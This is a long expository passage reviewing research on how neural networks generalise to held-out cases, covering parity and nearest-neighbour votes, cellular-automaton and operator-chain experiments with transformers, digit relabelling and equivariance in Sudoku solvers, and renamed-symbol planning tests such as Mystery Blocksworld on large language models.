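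*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that generalisation also depends on the mix of training examples when models write out their steps and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Models trained on a mixture that included simple problems generalised to hard ones, even when the mixture contained no hard problems. Without the simple problems, the models did not generalise at all.

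## Held-out cases whose nearest neighbours give the wrong answer

Experimenters usually choose held-out cases at random, so most of them closely resemble some training cases. In many tasks, similar inputs tend to have the same answer, and a network can then score well by giving the answer of the most similar training case, without learning the rule.

Suppose the answer for three bits is 1 if at least one of them is 1. We hold out each of the eight possible inputs in turn and predict its answer by majority vote among its nearest neighbours, the three inputs that differ from it in one bit. The vote is right for every input except 000, so it scores 87.5% on held-out cases without using the rule.

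### The vote on three bits

Parity, which is 1 for an odd number of ones, removes this help, because every nearest neighbour has the wrong answer. With two bits the rule is called XOR, or "exclusive or". If the held-out input is 000, whose correct answer is 0, the other seven inputs are:

| Bits that differ from 000 | Inputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
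| 3 | 111 | 1 |

The three nearest neighbours all vote for 1, which is the wrong answer. Adding the three neighbours at distance two, one at a time, changes the vote to 3–1, then 3–2, then a 3–3 tie. The seventh neighbour makes it 4–3 for the wrong answer. The same happens whichever input is left out.

In a study of March 2026, Gray proved a general version in which closer neighbours may count for more. Let w(d) be the weight of a vote from distance d, where w is never negative and never grows with distance. The support for the right answer minus the support for the wrong one is

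3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3).

This can't be positive, because w(1) is at least as large as w(2). It is zero only if w(1) = w(2) and w(3) = 0, which is the tie at six neighbours. The theorem is therefore only that the vote never favours the right answer, since a tie-break could still pick that answer by chance. If each extra step multiplies the weight by the same factor r, between 0 and 1, the margin for n bits is (1 − r)ⁿ − 1. This is always negative, so no tie can occur. With three bits and r = ½, the margin is −7/8.

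Gray extended the proof to Gaussian-process and kernel ridge regression, which predict from weighted similarities, and to decision trees, which split inputs into groups one bit at a time. Any group in which at least one bit still varies contains equally many inputs with each answer. Holding out one input therefore gives the wrong answer a majority of one in that input's group, and the tree predicts the majority answer.

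These proofs all measure similarity by how many input bits differ. Comparing inputs with well-chosen reference points can solve parity. For three bits, four points are enough: (0, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) and (1, 1, 1), with the answers 0, 1, 0 and 1. Every input is closest to the point that matches its number of ones. But choosing these points requires already knowing that the answer depends on the number of ones. A network could also learn a representation in which similar inputs have the same parity, which the proofs don't rule out.

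### An old failure and a dispute about it

Researchers have long used parity to test neural networks, but they usually trained on the complete table, which left no unseen cases for testing generalisation. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, trained networks on 15 of the 16 four-bit inputs and tested them on the remaining one. He varied the number of hidden units from 3 to 80 and, for each size, collected 20 runs in which the network had learned the training cases. At every size, the error on the missing case was much worse than chance. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, reported that C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, got the missing case wrong no matter which of the 16 inputs was left out.

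His explanation was that leaving out a case creates a false correlation. In the complete table, no single bit carries any information about the answer. Without 000, the three-bit inputs that begin with 0 are 001, 010 and 011, with answers 1, 1 and 0. A zero in first place goes with the answer 1 two times out of three, and so does a zero in second or third place. Every bit of 000 therefore favours the answer 1, although the correct answer is 0.

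Thornton found a similar failure on a task that looked nothing like arithmetic, in which the answer to "person consumes heat" was "yes" and the answer to "computer consumes heat" was "no". Replacing the words with numbers turns the task into modular addition. When he gave every word its own input, networks with only two hidden units reliably got the held-out case right. The same encoding didn't help with four-bit parity.

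Replying to an article by Clark and Thornton, Damper (1997) argued in *Parity is not a generalisation problem* that such failures reveal nothing about learning in general or about backpropagation, the method these networks used to compute their weight changes. A good reason to agree is that fifteen labelled cases fit two tables, one for each possible answer to the sixteenth, and nothing in the data favours the parity table. A learner therefore needs some other reason to prefer it, even with only one case missing, though Thornton thought it suspect to call generalisation impossible in that situation. Marcus's copying task had the same ambiguity.

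Bengio, Delalleau and Roux (2005) argued in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that methods based on local similarity struggle with functions that change often from one input to the next, because these methods predict mostly from an input's training neighbours. Such functions can still have short descriptions, as parity does, so they suggested that learners that don't rely on neighbours might be able to learn them.

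### What transformers prefer when the data leave a choice

Some kinds of simplicity do not favour parity. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) considers training data that cover one part of the input space completely and omit the rest. Many functions fit such data equally well, including the minimum-degree interpolator, which does so with the lowest-degree polynomial terms.

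For XOR, this candidate gives the wrong answer. Write the bits and the answers as +1 and −1, so that XOR becomes the product x₁x₂, and hold out the input (−1, −1). The simpler function

x₁ + x₂ − 1

matches the product on the other three inputs. On the held-out one it gives −3, while the right answer is +1. With n bits, the lower-degree function gives −(2ⁿ − 1) times the right answer, so it is wrong for parity of any length.

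Transformers trained directly on such data behave as this account predicts. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained a standard transformer on three of the four XOR cases. In each of five runs, it scored 100% on those three and 0% on the fourth. They then added a mask, a set of trainable numbers that make attention between particular positions stronger or weaker, and set its starting values by hand to suit the task. With the mask, the transformer got the fourth case right in all five runs. When they put the same pattern into the initial attention weights instead, accuracy on the fourth case stayed at 0%, and training tended to erase the pattern.

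The mask also helped on ordinary arithmetic. Trained on 3% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, the standard transformer multiplied 6.5% of the remaining pairs correctly, and the masked one 77.5%. But the mask's designer has to know which positions should interact, much as the designer of a name-invariant network has to know which symbols are interchangeable.

The preference for low degree isn't universal either. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer that had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1. Five of the bits made no difference during training, so a minimum-degree function would ignore them, but the transformer was right on every test input in which one of those five was 0. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) showed in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that transformers may also depart from the minimum-degree function when inputs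 can take more than two values and the network receives them as plain integers.

### A missing entry that leaves traces

In Gray's experiment, the data contained indirect evidence about the missing case that favoured parity. The experiment used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once at each step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of the cells on either side. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so the rule is a table with eight entries. In the automaton called Rule 150, the table is three-bit parity.

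Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, had already trained transformers on rows produced by many rules. The transformers generalised across rules and predicted the next row accurately, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict a row several steps ahead without seeing the rows in between. Gray used one rule at a time and hid one entry of its table. Whenever a cell and its two neighbours matched the hidden entry, Gray left the network's prediction for that cell out of training, so the network never received the answer directly.

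The answer still affects later rows. Suppose the hidden entry is 000 and part of the first row is

1 0 0 0 1.

In the next row, the three middle cells are 1, h and 1, where h is the hidden answer. These cells determine the middle cell of the row after that. If h is 0, the entry for 101 applies and that middle cell is 0. If h is 1, the entry for 111 applies and it is 1. The training data include both entries and also show that the cell is 0, so h must be 0.

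Flipping one input to XOR always flips the output, so a wrong value always changes the cells that depend on it. This makes the indirect evidence unusually clear. It is also why a similarity vote among the nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

Gray trained two-layer transformers in three ways:

- With *soft unrolling*, the network's predictions for one row became its input for the next, as probabilities rather than as 0s and 1s. An error in a later row could then adjust the earlier prediction that caused it.
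- With *hard unrolling*, the network passed on definite 0s and 1s. It still predicted several steps, but the correction couldn't pass back through the rounding.
- With *no unrolling*, the network didn't build on its own predictions.

Accuracy on the hidden entry was 96.7% with soft unrolling, 65.5% with hard unrolling and 63.1% with none. On Rule D, which similarity can partly predict, all ten runs with soft unrolling recovered the missing entry, and none of the ten without it did. Predicting several steps is therefore not enough unless later errors can correct earlier predictions.

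Pure parity was harder, and after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) only 8 of 80 runs on Rule 150 had recovered the missing entry. When Gray trained for longer with the hidden entries that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The best networks reached 100%, but individual runs tended to either succeed or fail completely. Accuracy on the hidden entry usually stayed low until accuracy on the visible ones reached about 85%, then rose quickly. This fits the worked example, where a wrong guess for h causes a recognisable error only if the network already gets 101 and 111 right.

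Rules that depend on five cells have 32 entries. Gray's networks learned some of these rules within 50 epochs even with eight entries hidden. The 24 visible entries provided more indirect evidence. Within a single rule, hiding more entries made the task harder.

### What the missing entry required

Gray also wrote an equation solver for the automaton that could determine the hidden answer in every sample from two time steps. The network therefore had to infer an unlabelled entry from data that fully determined it, so Damper's objection to the older parity tests doesn't apply. The result also doesn't conflict with Ma and colleagues' 0%, because their three XOR cases contained no evidence about the fourth.

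Inferring the entry doesn't require any knowledge of XOR. Consider a lookup table with eight adjustable numbers, one for each combination of three cells, trained with soft unrolling. Let q be its current guess for h. Once the visible entries are right, its prediction for the later cell in the example is

(1 − q) × 0 + q × 1 = q.

The target is 0, so training lowers q until the missing entry is correct. Because the table applies the same entries at every cell and every step, it gets the missing entry right without generalising from one entry to another. Recovering that entry is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the parity pattern in the other seven.

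Gray inspected successful networks and found that their outputs had the form of XOR, but any network that gets all eight entries right has that form, however it computes them. Gray's proof that a single transformer block can carry out every rule of this type also uses something like a lookup table. Two attention heads fetch the neighbouring cells, and eight units each detect one combination.

The comparison with similarity methods is uneven for the same reason. A vote among the seven visible entries cannot use later rows. Gray also trained nearest-neighbour models and random forests on the automaton's starting rows, with visible cells from four later steps as targets. But neither method applies one rule repeatedly, so neither can trace a later error back to a missing entry.

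For two of the eight hidden entries, Gray reports that some of the networks that failed had settled on an alternative rule consistent with their training. This is puzzling because, if the data determine the missing entry, applying a different table to 0s and 1s should produce visible errors. One possible explanation is that the networks passed on probabilities, since an intermediate value such as 0.8 can carry information that a 0 or 1 can't.

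### Operator chains

Gray's other experiment used ordinary next-token training. The network, which had about 180,000 parameters, received five integers and had to work out which two operators, applied one after the other, connected them, then write out the derivation. The seven operators, which included XOR, OR and bit shifts, gave 49 ordered pairs. In each run, Gray left one pair out of training and used about 3,000 examples of each of the other 48.

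Gray studied four of the pairs under three conditions. In the first, the network wrote intermediate values and the operators' usual symbols. In the second, arbitrary letters replaced the operator symbols. In the third, the network gave only the operators. The table shows accuracy on the missing pair, averaged over three runs, with kernel ridge regression for comparison.

| Missing pair | Usual symbols | Arbitrary letters | Operators only | Kernel ridge |
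|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 73.0% | 29.1% | 13.8% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 65.9% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 56.3% | 33.3% | 3.2% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 24.6% | 6.1% | 7.2% |

On pairs from training, accuracy was 88–94% whichever pair was missing. Across the 49 missing pairs, the network averaged 41.8% (range 9.2% to 73.2%), while kernel ridge regression averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 18.2%. Right shift discards the last bit of a number, so different inputs can give the same result. Gray suggests that this leaves less evidence about the operator and lets the network fit the training chains with an approximation.

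A nearest-neighbour method and a simple feedforward network both scored exactly 0% on every missing pair. These scores suggest that they could predict only pairs they had seen, in which case no measure of similarity could have helped them. A stronger baseline estimated each operator's truth table from the training chains and then tried every pair of operators. It scored at least 99.2% on each of the seven missing pairs that Gray reports in detail. The training data therefore contained nearly all the information needed to identify these pairs, but the transformer recovered only part of it.

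The arbitrary letters are a weaker test than they seem, because this network started from random weights and had no more prior knowledge of the usual symbol for XOR than of the letter A. Swapping one token for another throughout training should change the results only through random variation between runs. Each letter also kept its meaning from example to example, unlike the letters in Todd and colleagues' groups. The test would be harder for a language model already trained on text containing the usual symbols.

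Writing out intermediate values made a large difference in all four cases, which may help explain why models have done worse on other tests of new combinations. The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* describes experiments by Wang and colleagues in which transformers failed to combine separately learned facts into new chains, though they did generalise to new comparisons.

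### The argument over interpolation

Gray uses these results to argue against the view that transformers can only interpolate, meaning that they predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. On that view, which Gray associates with Marcus among others, the architecture limits what such systems can do. One success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and Gray's networks succeeded where every vote based on the visible entries fails.

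Whether Gray's result is a counterexample depends on what counts as interpolation. It is one if interpolation means predicting from similarity between raw inputs, but not if the term also covers similarity between a network's internal representations. The transformer in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof predicts from similarity between internal representations, yet it handles unseen symbols. Calling that interpolation is reasonable, but the term then no longer implies that the network has failed to learn the rule.

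Gray accepts a weaker version of the opposing view, that transformers often rely on interpolation where it works. Ma and colleagues' standard transformer shows that a similar tendency can persist where it gives the wrong answer.

These results are limited evidence about language models. Language models usually learn to predict each token from the real text before it, so error signals don't pass back through their own earlier predictions as they do in soft unrolling. The operator-chain experiment avoided this difficulty, but every operator in it appeared with its label in other pairs, and only the combination was new. Neither experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can recover an entry that never had a label.

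Gray argues that natural text may contain more indirect evidence than these small tasks do, because it includes proofs, calculations and programs whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Natural text is also noisier, and its rules are less strict. Gray leaves open which effect is stronger, and whether language models have a threshold like the 85% one seen in the small networks.

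## Sudoku and the relabelling of digits

A standard Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. A puzzle supplies some of the digits, called clues, and has exactly one solution. The digits serve only as labels, so swapping all the 1s and 5s in a puzzle produces another valid puzzle, and the same swap turns the old solution into the new one. The same holds for all 9! = 362,880 ways to relabel the digits, so solving Sudoku is equivariant under relabelling.

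Some changes of position also keep a grid valid. Three rows that pass through the same boxes form a band. Rows can be swapped within a band, whole bands can be swapped, and the same goes for columns. Rows can also be turned into columns. Swapping two rows from different bands usually isn't valid, because a box could then contain a digit twice. The valid moves produce 3,359,232 arrangements of the cells, so with relabelling a single grid can have up to 1.2 trillion versions. Few other tasks used to test neural networks have such a large and exactly known set of symmetries.

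### How a random split leaks

In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (July 2026), Komissarov checked whether any solutions to his test puzzles were copies of training solutions with the digits relabelled or the cells rearranged. He had generated puzzles of three sizes, removed exact duplicates and split the rest at random. He then gave each solution a fingerprint that relabelling the digits doesn't change, and compared solutions under every valid rearrangement of the cells.

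| Grid | Test puzzles | Same solution in training | Symmetric version in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 300 | 298 | 300 |
| 6×6 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 9×9 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Only 288 valid 4×4 grids exist, so a network can memorise them all and pick one that matches the clues. The 6×6 training and test sets probably overlap too, once symmetry is taken into account. Only about fifty 6×6 grids are distinct under symmetry, and a random training set of 1,020 puzzles is likely to include a version of each. Komissarov concludes that every 6×6 split must have this overlap, but this is too strong, because an experimenter could reserve some of the fifty or so grids, with all their symmetric versions, for the test.

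A network may not have benefited from a symmetric twin of a test solution in its training data, because the two puzzles can have their clues in different places and an ordinary network has no built-in way to recognise the twin. But augmentation can make this leak direct, because relabelling the training puzzles may produce the test solution itself. A symmetry-disjoint split prevents this, since relabelling never takes a grid out of its orbit. The 9×9 puzzles therefore give the best evidence about augmentation.

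AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code for this study, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Komissarov's direction. He compared the paper's main numbers with the raw results but did not review all the code line by line.

### First-pass poisoning

Komissarov's solver is a variant of the Lattice Deduction Transformer, which Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*. The solver keeps a list of possible digits, or candidates, for every cell. It works in rounds:

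1. The network estimates how likely each candidate is to belong to the solution, and the solver removes those below about 10%.
2. If no cell changed and some still have several candidates, the solver picks one of these cells and guesses a digit.
3. If it detects a contradiction, it returns to an earlier state and tries again.

In Komissarov's version, an exact checker compares every completed grid with the rules, and the solver gives no answer unless the grid passes.

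Suppose the right digit for a cell is 7, and the network removes 7 in the first round, before the solver has guessed anything. No later round can add it back, and restarting doesn't help because the network receives the same clues and makes the same mistake. Komissarov calls this "first-pass poisoning".

The solver always fails on a poisoned puzzle, but it could also fail for other reasons, such as a bad guess later on. To find out how often other causes led to failure, Komissarov tested it on 180 hard 6×6 puzzles with 14 clues each, compared with 20 in training. The first pass poisoned 43 of them, and the solver failed on exactly those 43 and solved the other 137. In two more training runs, with 49 and 38 poisoned puzzles, the failures again matched the poisoned puzzles exactly. A larger search budget made no difference, and neither did a stricter threshold that removed only candidates below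 2%, so the network's errors were made with high confidence.

A single pass of the solver left exactly one candidate in every blank cell of the standard 6×6 test puzzles, although its design suggests step-by-step deduction. The training target encourages this because it consists of all the digits that appear in some solution consistent with the current state. For a puzzle with one solution, that is the finished grid.

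### Training on relabelled digits

Komissarov then trained the network on 9×9 puzzles with 25 clues, using the symmetry-disjoint split. In one condition the digits kept their original names, and in the other each puzzle's digits were randomly relabelled every time it was used in training. Both conditions used the same architecture, original puzzles and number of training steps.

Without relabelling, three training runs solved 0, 0 and 1 of the 180 test puzzles. With relabelling, they solved 96.5% ± 0.3. The first pass filled in almost the whole grid in both conditions, but only 58–59% of the digits it filled in were right without relabelling, compared with 99.8–99.9% with it. All 19 failures with relabelling, across the three runs, were again poisoned puzzles.

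One explanation is that a network trained with fixed digit names can learn accidental patterns in a limited training set, such as a 7 in one cell often going with a 3 in another. Relabelling the digits removes these patterns. An ordinary backtracking program solves the puzzles in a fraction of a millisecond.

Augmentation doesn't help every network. Komissarov's network is given the information about which cells share a row, column or box. On 6×6 puzzles, augmentation raised its accuracy from 98.9% to 100%. The same augmentation lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 0% in a network that had to learn these relations from cell positions. Komissarov suspects that this network needed more than the 5,000 training steps it had, because relabelling gives a network more to learn, but he did not test longer training with augmentation.

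Davis and colleagues found a similar contrast on mazes when they augmented the training data with rotations and reflections. The best accuracy of the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that applies the same layers repeatedly, fell from 91.9% to 21.3%. The best accuracy of the related Hierarchical Reasoning Model rose slightly, from 82.2% to 84.6%.

Two networks trained with the same augmentation can also differ widely in accuracy. Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, compared a standard transformer with a modified one that keeps values separate from the signals that control how the network uses them. On 11 datasets of logical tasks, with ten original training examples each, the modified network was 26 percentage points more accurate on average.

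### Relabelling at test time

An exactly equivariant network gives the same answer to every relabelled copy of a puzzle once the experimenter undoes the relabelling, so combining the answers to several copies would change nothing. If combining them improves accuracy, and the runs differ in no other way, the network isn't exactly equivariant.

Komissarov applied this to the networks that had trained on 6×6 puzzles without relabelling. In each round, the solver relabels the grid in several random ways, runs the network on each copy and translates the results back. It keeps a candidate if the network keeps it in any of the copies. Suppose the right digit for a cell is 7, but the network keeps only 4 when given the original labels. If it keeps the right digit in a copy where 7 is relabelled as 2, the combined list is 4 and 7, and the solver can still find the solution.

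This raised accuracy on the hard 6×6 set from 72.8–78.9% to 100% in all three training runs, without further training. For the run with 43 poisoned puzzles, four relabelled copies reduced the poisoned share from 23.9% to 5.0%, and eight copies reduced it to 1.7%. The solver still solved every puzzle because it draws new relabellings in each round and can recover from an error in the first.

If the errors under different relabellings were independent, four copies of each puzzle would have left at most 0.239⁴, or about 0.3%, of the puzzles poisoned. The actual share was 5.0%, so some mistakes recur under many relabellings.

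Komissarov also tested whether the relabelling itself was responsible. The table shows how many of the 180 puzzles remained poisoned when the solver combined eight passes of different kinds.

| Change between passes | Poisoned puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Cells rearranged | 27 |
| Digits relabelled | 3 |
| Both | 5 |

Repeating the same pass had no effect, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Most of the errors depended on the names of the digits. Averaging the network's estimates over eight relabelled copies, rather than keeping a candidate if any copy kept it, solved 97.8% of the puzzles. The average can still fall below the threshold when only one or two copies give a high estimate for the right digit.

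The method also solved all 180 of the 9×9 test puzzles when Komissarov used it with a network trained on relabelled digits. That network was already accurate, but it still gave different answers when the digits were renamed. Training on relabelled puzzles had made the network more equivariant, but not exactly so.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 2025 network, shows the same gap between accuracy and equivariance. It passes its internal state through the same layers up to 16 times and can revise its whole answer each time. Its developers trained it on transformed versions of 1,000 very hard puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme collection. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measured its exact accuracy, the share of puzzles with every cell right, at 55.0%.

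They then gave the network nine relabelled copies of each test puzzle, translated the answers back and took a majority vote, excluding any run that had not stopped within the time limit. Exact accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points to 73.2%. The network always gives the same answer to the same input, so the gain must come from the relabelling.

Ren and Liu found this surprising because the network had already trained on transformed puzzles. Such training can make a network equally accurate *on average* under every relabelling, while the versions it fails on still differ from puzzle to puzzle. A vote across versions can then recover answers that the network misses on a single version.

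They reached 96.9% by adding two other methods. One was to include easier versions of the training puzzles. The other was to combine the answers of ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. Their results make it possible to separate the contribution of relabelling:

| Other methods used | Without relabelled copies | With relabelled copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 73.2% |
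| Easier training puzzles | 59.9% | 78.4% |
| Ten saved networks | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Both | 79.3% | 96.9% |

Depending on the other methods used, relabelling adds 17.6 to 21.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 42% to 51% of the full rise from 55.0% to 96.9%. But on mazes, where the equivalent change was to swap the start and the goal, accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 76.7%.

Ren and Liu explain the benefit by following the network's internal state. On many puzzles, the state settles near a wrong answer and stays there for several passes. Sometimes it then jumps to the right answer, and sometimes it never leaves. In one example they examined, the wrong answer broke few of Sudoku's rules, and small changes to it broke more. A relabelled copy can take the network along a different path, which gives it another chance to avoid getting stuck. They conclude that the network is closer to guessing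 than to reasoning.

#### Failure with one empty cell

Ren and Liu also gave the network grids with only one row or one cell missing. Anyone who knows the rules can fill a single empty cell by finding the missing digit. The network reached the right answer and kept it only about 75% of the time on these easy puzzles, and it could change digits that were already there.

A general procedure for Sudoku would be unlikely to fail on such simple puzzles, but the network had trained only on very hard ones, so nearly complete grids were unlike its training inputs. When Ren and Liu added a partly completed copy of each training puzzle, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

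The extra training data also made the network treat different digits more alike. When Ren and Liu removed the same cells from different complete grids, the network's internal states now followed nearly identical paths. But relabelled copies still raised its accuracy from 59.9% to 78.4%, so it had not become equivariant on hard puzzles.

### The Lattice Deduction Transformer with and without augmentation

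Davis and colleagues tested their own solver on 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The solver has about 800,000 parameters, compared with 27 million for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Their augmentation combines digit relabelling with rotations and reflections of the grid, so their results don't isolate the effect of relabelling. They transform each training puzzle as it enters the solver. At test time, they apply a new transformation before each of the solver's steps and reverse it afterwards.

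The table compares networks each trained on 1,000 original puzzles. Davis and colleagues tested the less accurate networks on samples of the full test set.

| Augmentation in training | Augmentation at test time | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.988% |
| No | Yes | 96.54% |
| No | No | 31.6% |

Transforming the puzzle at test time raised accuracy by about 65 points, even though the network never trained on transformed puzzles. The 96.54% accuracy therefore depends heavily on symmetry. The solver runs 64 attempts in parallel for up to 1,000 rounds, so a mistake made under one labelling of the digits or one orientation may not recur under another.

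A separate experiment suggests that test-time augmentation matters much less once the network has trained on transformed puzzles. After a shorter training run, the solver scored 98.4% without transformations between steps and 99.9% with them. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of test-time augmentation, because Davis and colleagues also switched off these transformations during training.

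This solver uses a learned signal to detect contradictions and has no exact checker, so it can return an invalid grid. Augmentation in training also reduced wrong answers, from 3.46% of puzzles to 0.0003%. In most of the remaining failures, the solver ran out of time and gave no answer.

More training data can replace augmentation. When Davis and colleagues trained the same model on 3.8 million puzzles without augmentation, it solved 99.994%. In a large enough collection, the digits already appear in many different roles. High accuracy without augmentation therefore doesn't prove that a network has an equivariant procedure, and the score below 1% in Komissarov's unaugmented runs is not a general limit. His puzzles and training code were different, and even the solver in the last row of the table solved 31.6%.

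Randomising labels doesn't ensure that a network can solve larger puzzles. Davis and colleagues also trained the solver on "snowflake" Sudoku, which consists of hexagons joined in varying layouts. In the input, cells that must differ share a group number, and both the group numbers and the digit labels change at random in every training example. After training on puzzles with four to six hexagons, the solver got 99.3% right with seven hexagons but only 50.0% with ten. Training on puzzles with six to eight hexagons raised accuracy at ten to 98.9%.

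### When every symbol is equally possible

Sudoku's clues give a network the digits for some of the cells. Without clues, the digits are interchangeable. Komissarov examined this using graph colouring, where a solver assigns a colour to each node so that linked nodes have different colours. Any permutation of the colours turns one solution into another, a property called value symmetry.

He proves that if a graph has any solution, each node can take any colour. If a node is red in one solution, swapping red and blue throughout the graph gives another valid solution in which that node is blue. A perfect solver therefore can't remove any candidate before it makes a first choice.

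Exact equivariance doesn't avoid the problem. If the input x contains no colours, a relabelling σ leaves it unchanged, so σx = x and an equivariant network f must satisfy

f(x) = f(σx) = σf(x).

It has to give every colour the same score at each node. Something else, such as a random guess, must break the tie.

Komissarov trained his network to colour graphs of 40 nodes with three colours and no clues. In one run for each density, it solved 36.2% of problems when nodes averaged three links, 27.6% at 3.25 and none at 3.5 or more. Results varied widely between training runs. A conventional program typically needed about a millisecond for the same problems.

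Errors in the training data made the results worse. Komissarov used up to 12 sampled solutions for each graph, and if none of them gave a node a certain colour, the training target wrongly treated that colour as impossible. If the 12 solutions were independent and uniformly random, the chance of missing a given colour at a given node would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With 40 nodes and three colours, that is about one colour wrongly ruled out per graph. In a single test at four links per node, raising the limit to 48 solutions increased accuracy from 0% to 15.2%, while 12 times as much search increased it to only 1.9%.

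#### SATNet and visual Sudoku

Value symmetry also matters when a network has to learn what the symbols are. In visual Sudoku, the clues are images of handwritten digits, so the network has to read the digits and solve the puzzle. In 2019, Wang, Donti and colleagues introduced SATNet, a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples, and reported success on this task. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this success depended on labels identifying the digits in the clue images. Without those labels, SATNet solved 0% of the test puzzles.

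The rules of Sudoku can't replace labels for the handwritten digits. Suppose a network reads every handwritten 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. A valid grid remains valid, so checking the rules can't reveal the mistake. If h is the correct reading of the images, σh satisfies the rules equally well for each of the 362,880 relabellings σ. The rules can help a network work out which images show the same digit, but not which digit it is. Labels for eight of the nine digits would be enough to identify all nine, because only one name would be left for the ninth.

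This symmetry alone doesn't explain SATNet's 0%, because the training data still included labelled answers for the blank cells. If the two blanks in a row have the answers 1 and 4, none of the seven images in that row can show a 1 or a 4. Enough rows like this would identify every digit, but SATNet failed to learn from them.

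## Relabelling tests on large language models

Developers of large language models rarely publish their full training data, so an experimenter can't hold out a puzzle together with all its symmetric versions, as Komissarov did with Sudoku. The training text may even contain the exact test question and its answer. Renaming the symbols is therefore also a way to get a question the model hasn't seen.

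But unlike the digits in a Sudoku, the words in a question have meanings that the model learned elsewhere. If "pick up" becomes "attack", accuracy could fall for several reasons:

- *Lost memory:* the model had seen the question or a close copy, and no longer recognises it.
- *Lost meaning:* the old words helped the model to apply the rules, and the new ones don't help or even mislead it.
- *Harder text:* the new version is longer, splits into more tokens, or contains more arbitrary definitions to keep track of.

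Language models have already learned meanings for many symbols, unlike small networks trained on symbols whose meaning changes in every example. Relabelling can therefore lower a language model's accuracy even when it is not using a shortcut, so a drop is evidence of a shortcut only with further controls. A stable score is also ambiguous, because the model may recognise the original problem despite the new names.

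### Planning with meaningless action names

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a goal arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that renames the actions and facts. Picking up a block from the table becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", taking it off another block becomes "feast", and stacking it becomes "overcome". The fact "block b is on block c" becomes "object b craves object c". The prompt states all the rules in the new terms.

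In one problem, object b craves object c, and the goal is that c craves b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. In ordinary words, the solver takes b off c, puts it on the table, picks up c and stacks it on b.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Without a worked example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the original problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones. No conventional language model reached 5% on the renamed set. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It was an early reasoning model, trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

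A classical planning program solved every problem in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each. This control shows that renaming leaves the underlying problems equally hard, although the text of one version may still be harder to read.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether lost meaning explained the drop in performance by adding a key that translated every new term back into ordinary words. With the key, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems, compared with about 34% of the originals. Missing meanings therefore don't explain the whole gap, although the key also adds work, because the model has to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back.

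Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022, so a model could also have memorised the disguised version. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made another set that replaced the terms with random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". o1-preview solved 37.3% of this set, down from 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld. They also changed the format of the prompt, so the further drop may not be due to the names alone. The smaller o1-mini solved 56.6% of the original problems and 19.1% of Mystery Blocksworld, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 3.5% of the problems with random strings.

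### Unfamiliar tokens and misleading words

One objection to using random strings as names is that the test then measures how well a model handles strange tokens. A language model has to split each string into several pieces and reproduce all of them every time it uses the name.

Relabelling with ordinary words avoids most of this problem. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, wrote 14 new sets of names for Mystery Blocksworld and tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block puzzles. It solved 96% of the puzzles in ordinary Blocksworld and 35% with the original mystery names. Those names are all common English words, so strange tokens can't explain a drop that large.

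Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the sets of names. The model did worst when the new words suggested reversible actions, such as "open" and "close", or belonged to another coherent activity, such as gardening. It did better when the words were largely unrelated to one another. Because the logic was the same throughout, much of the difficulty seems to come from words whose usual meanings mislead the model.

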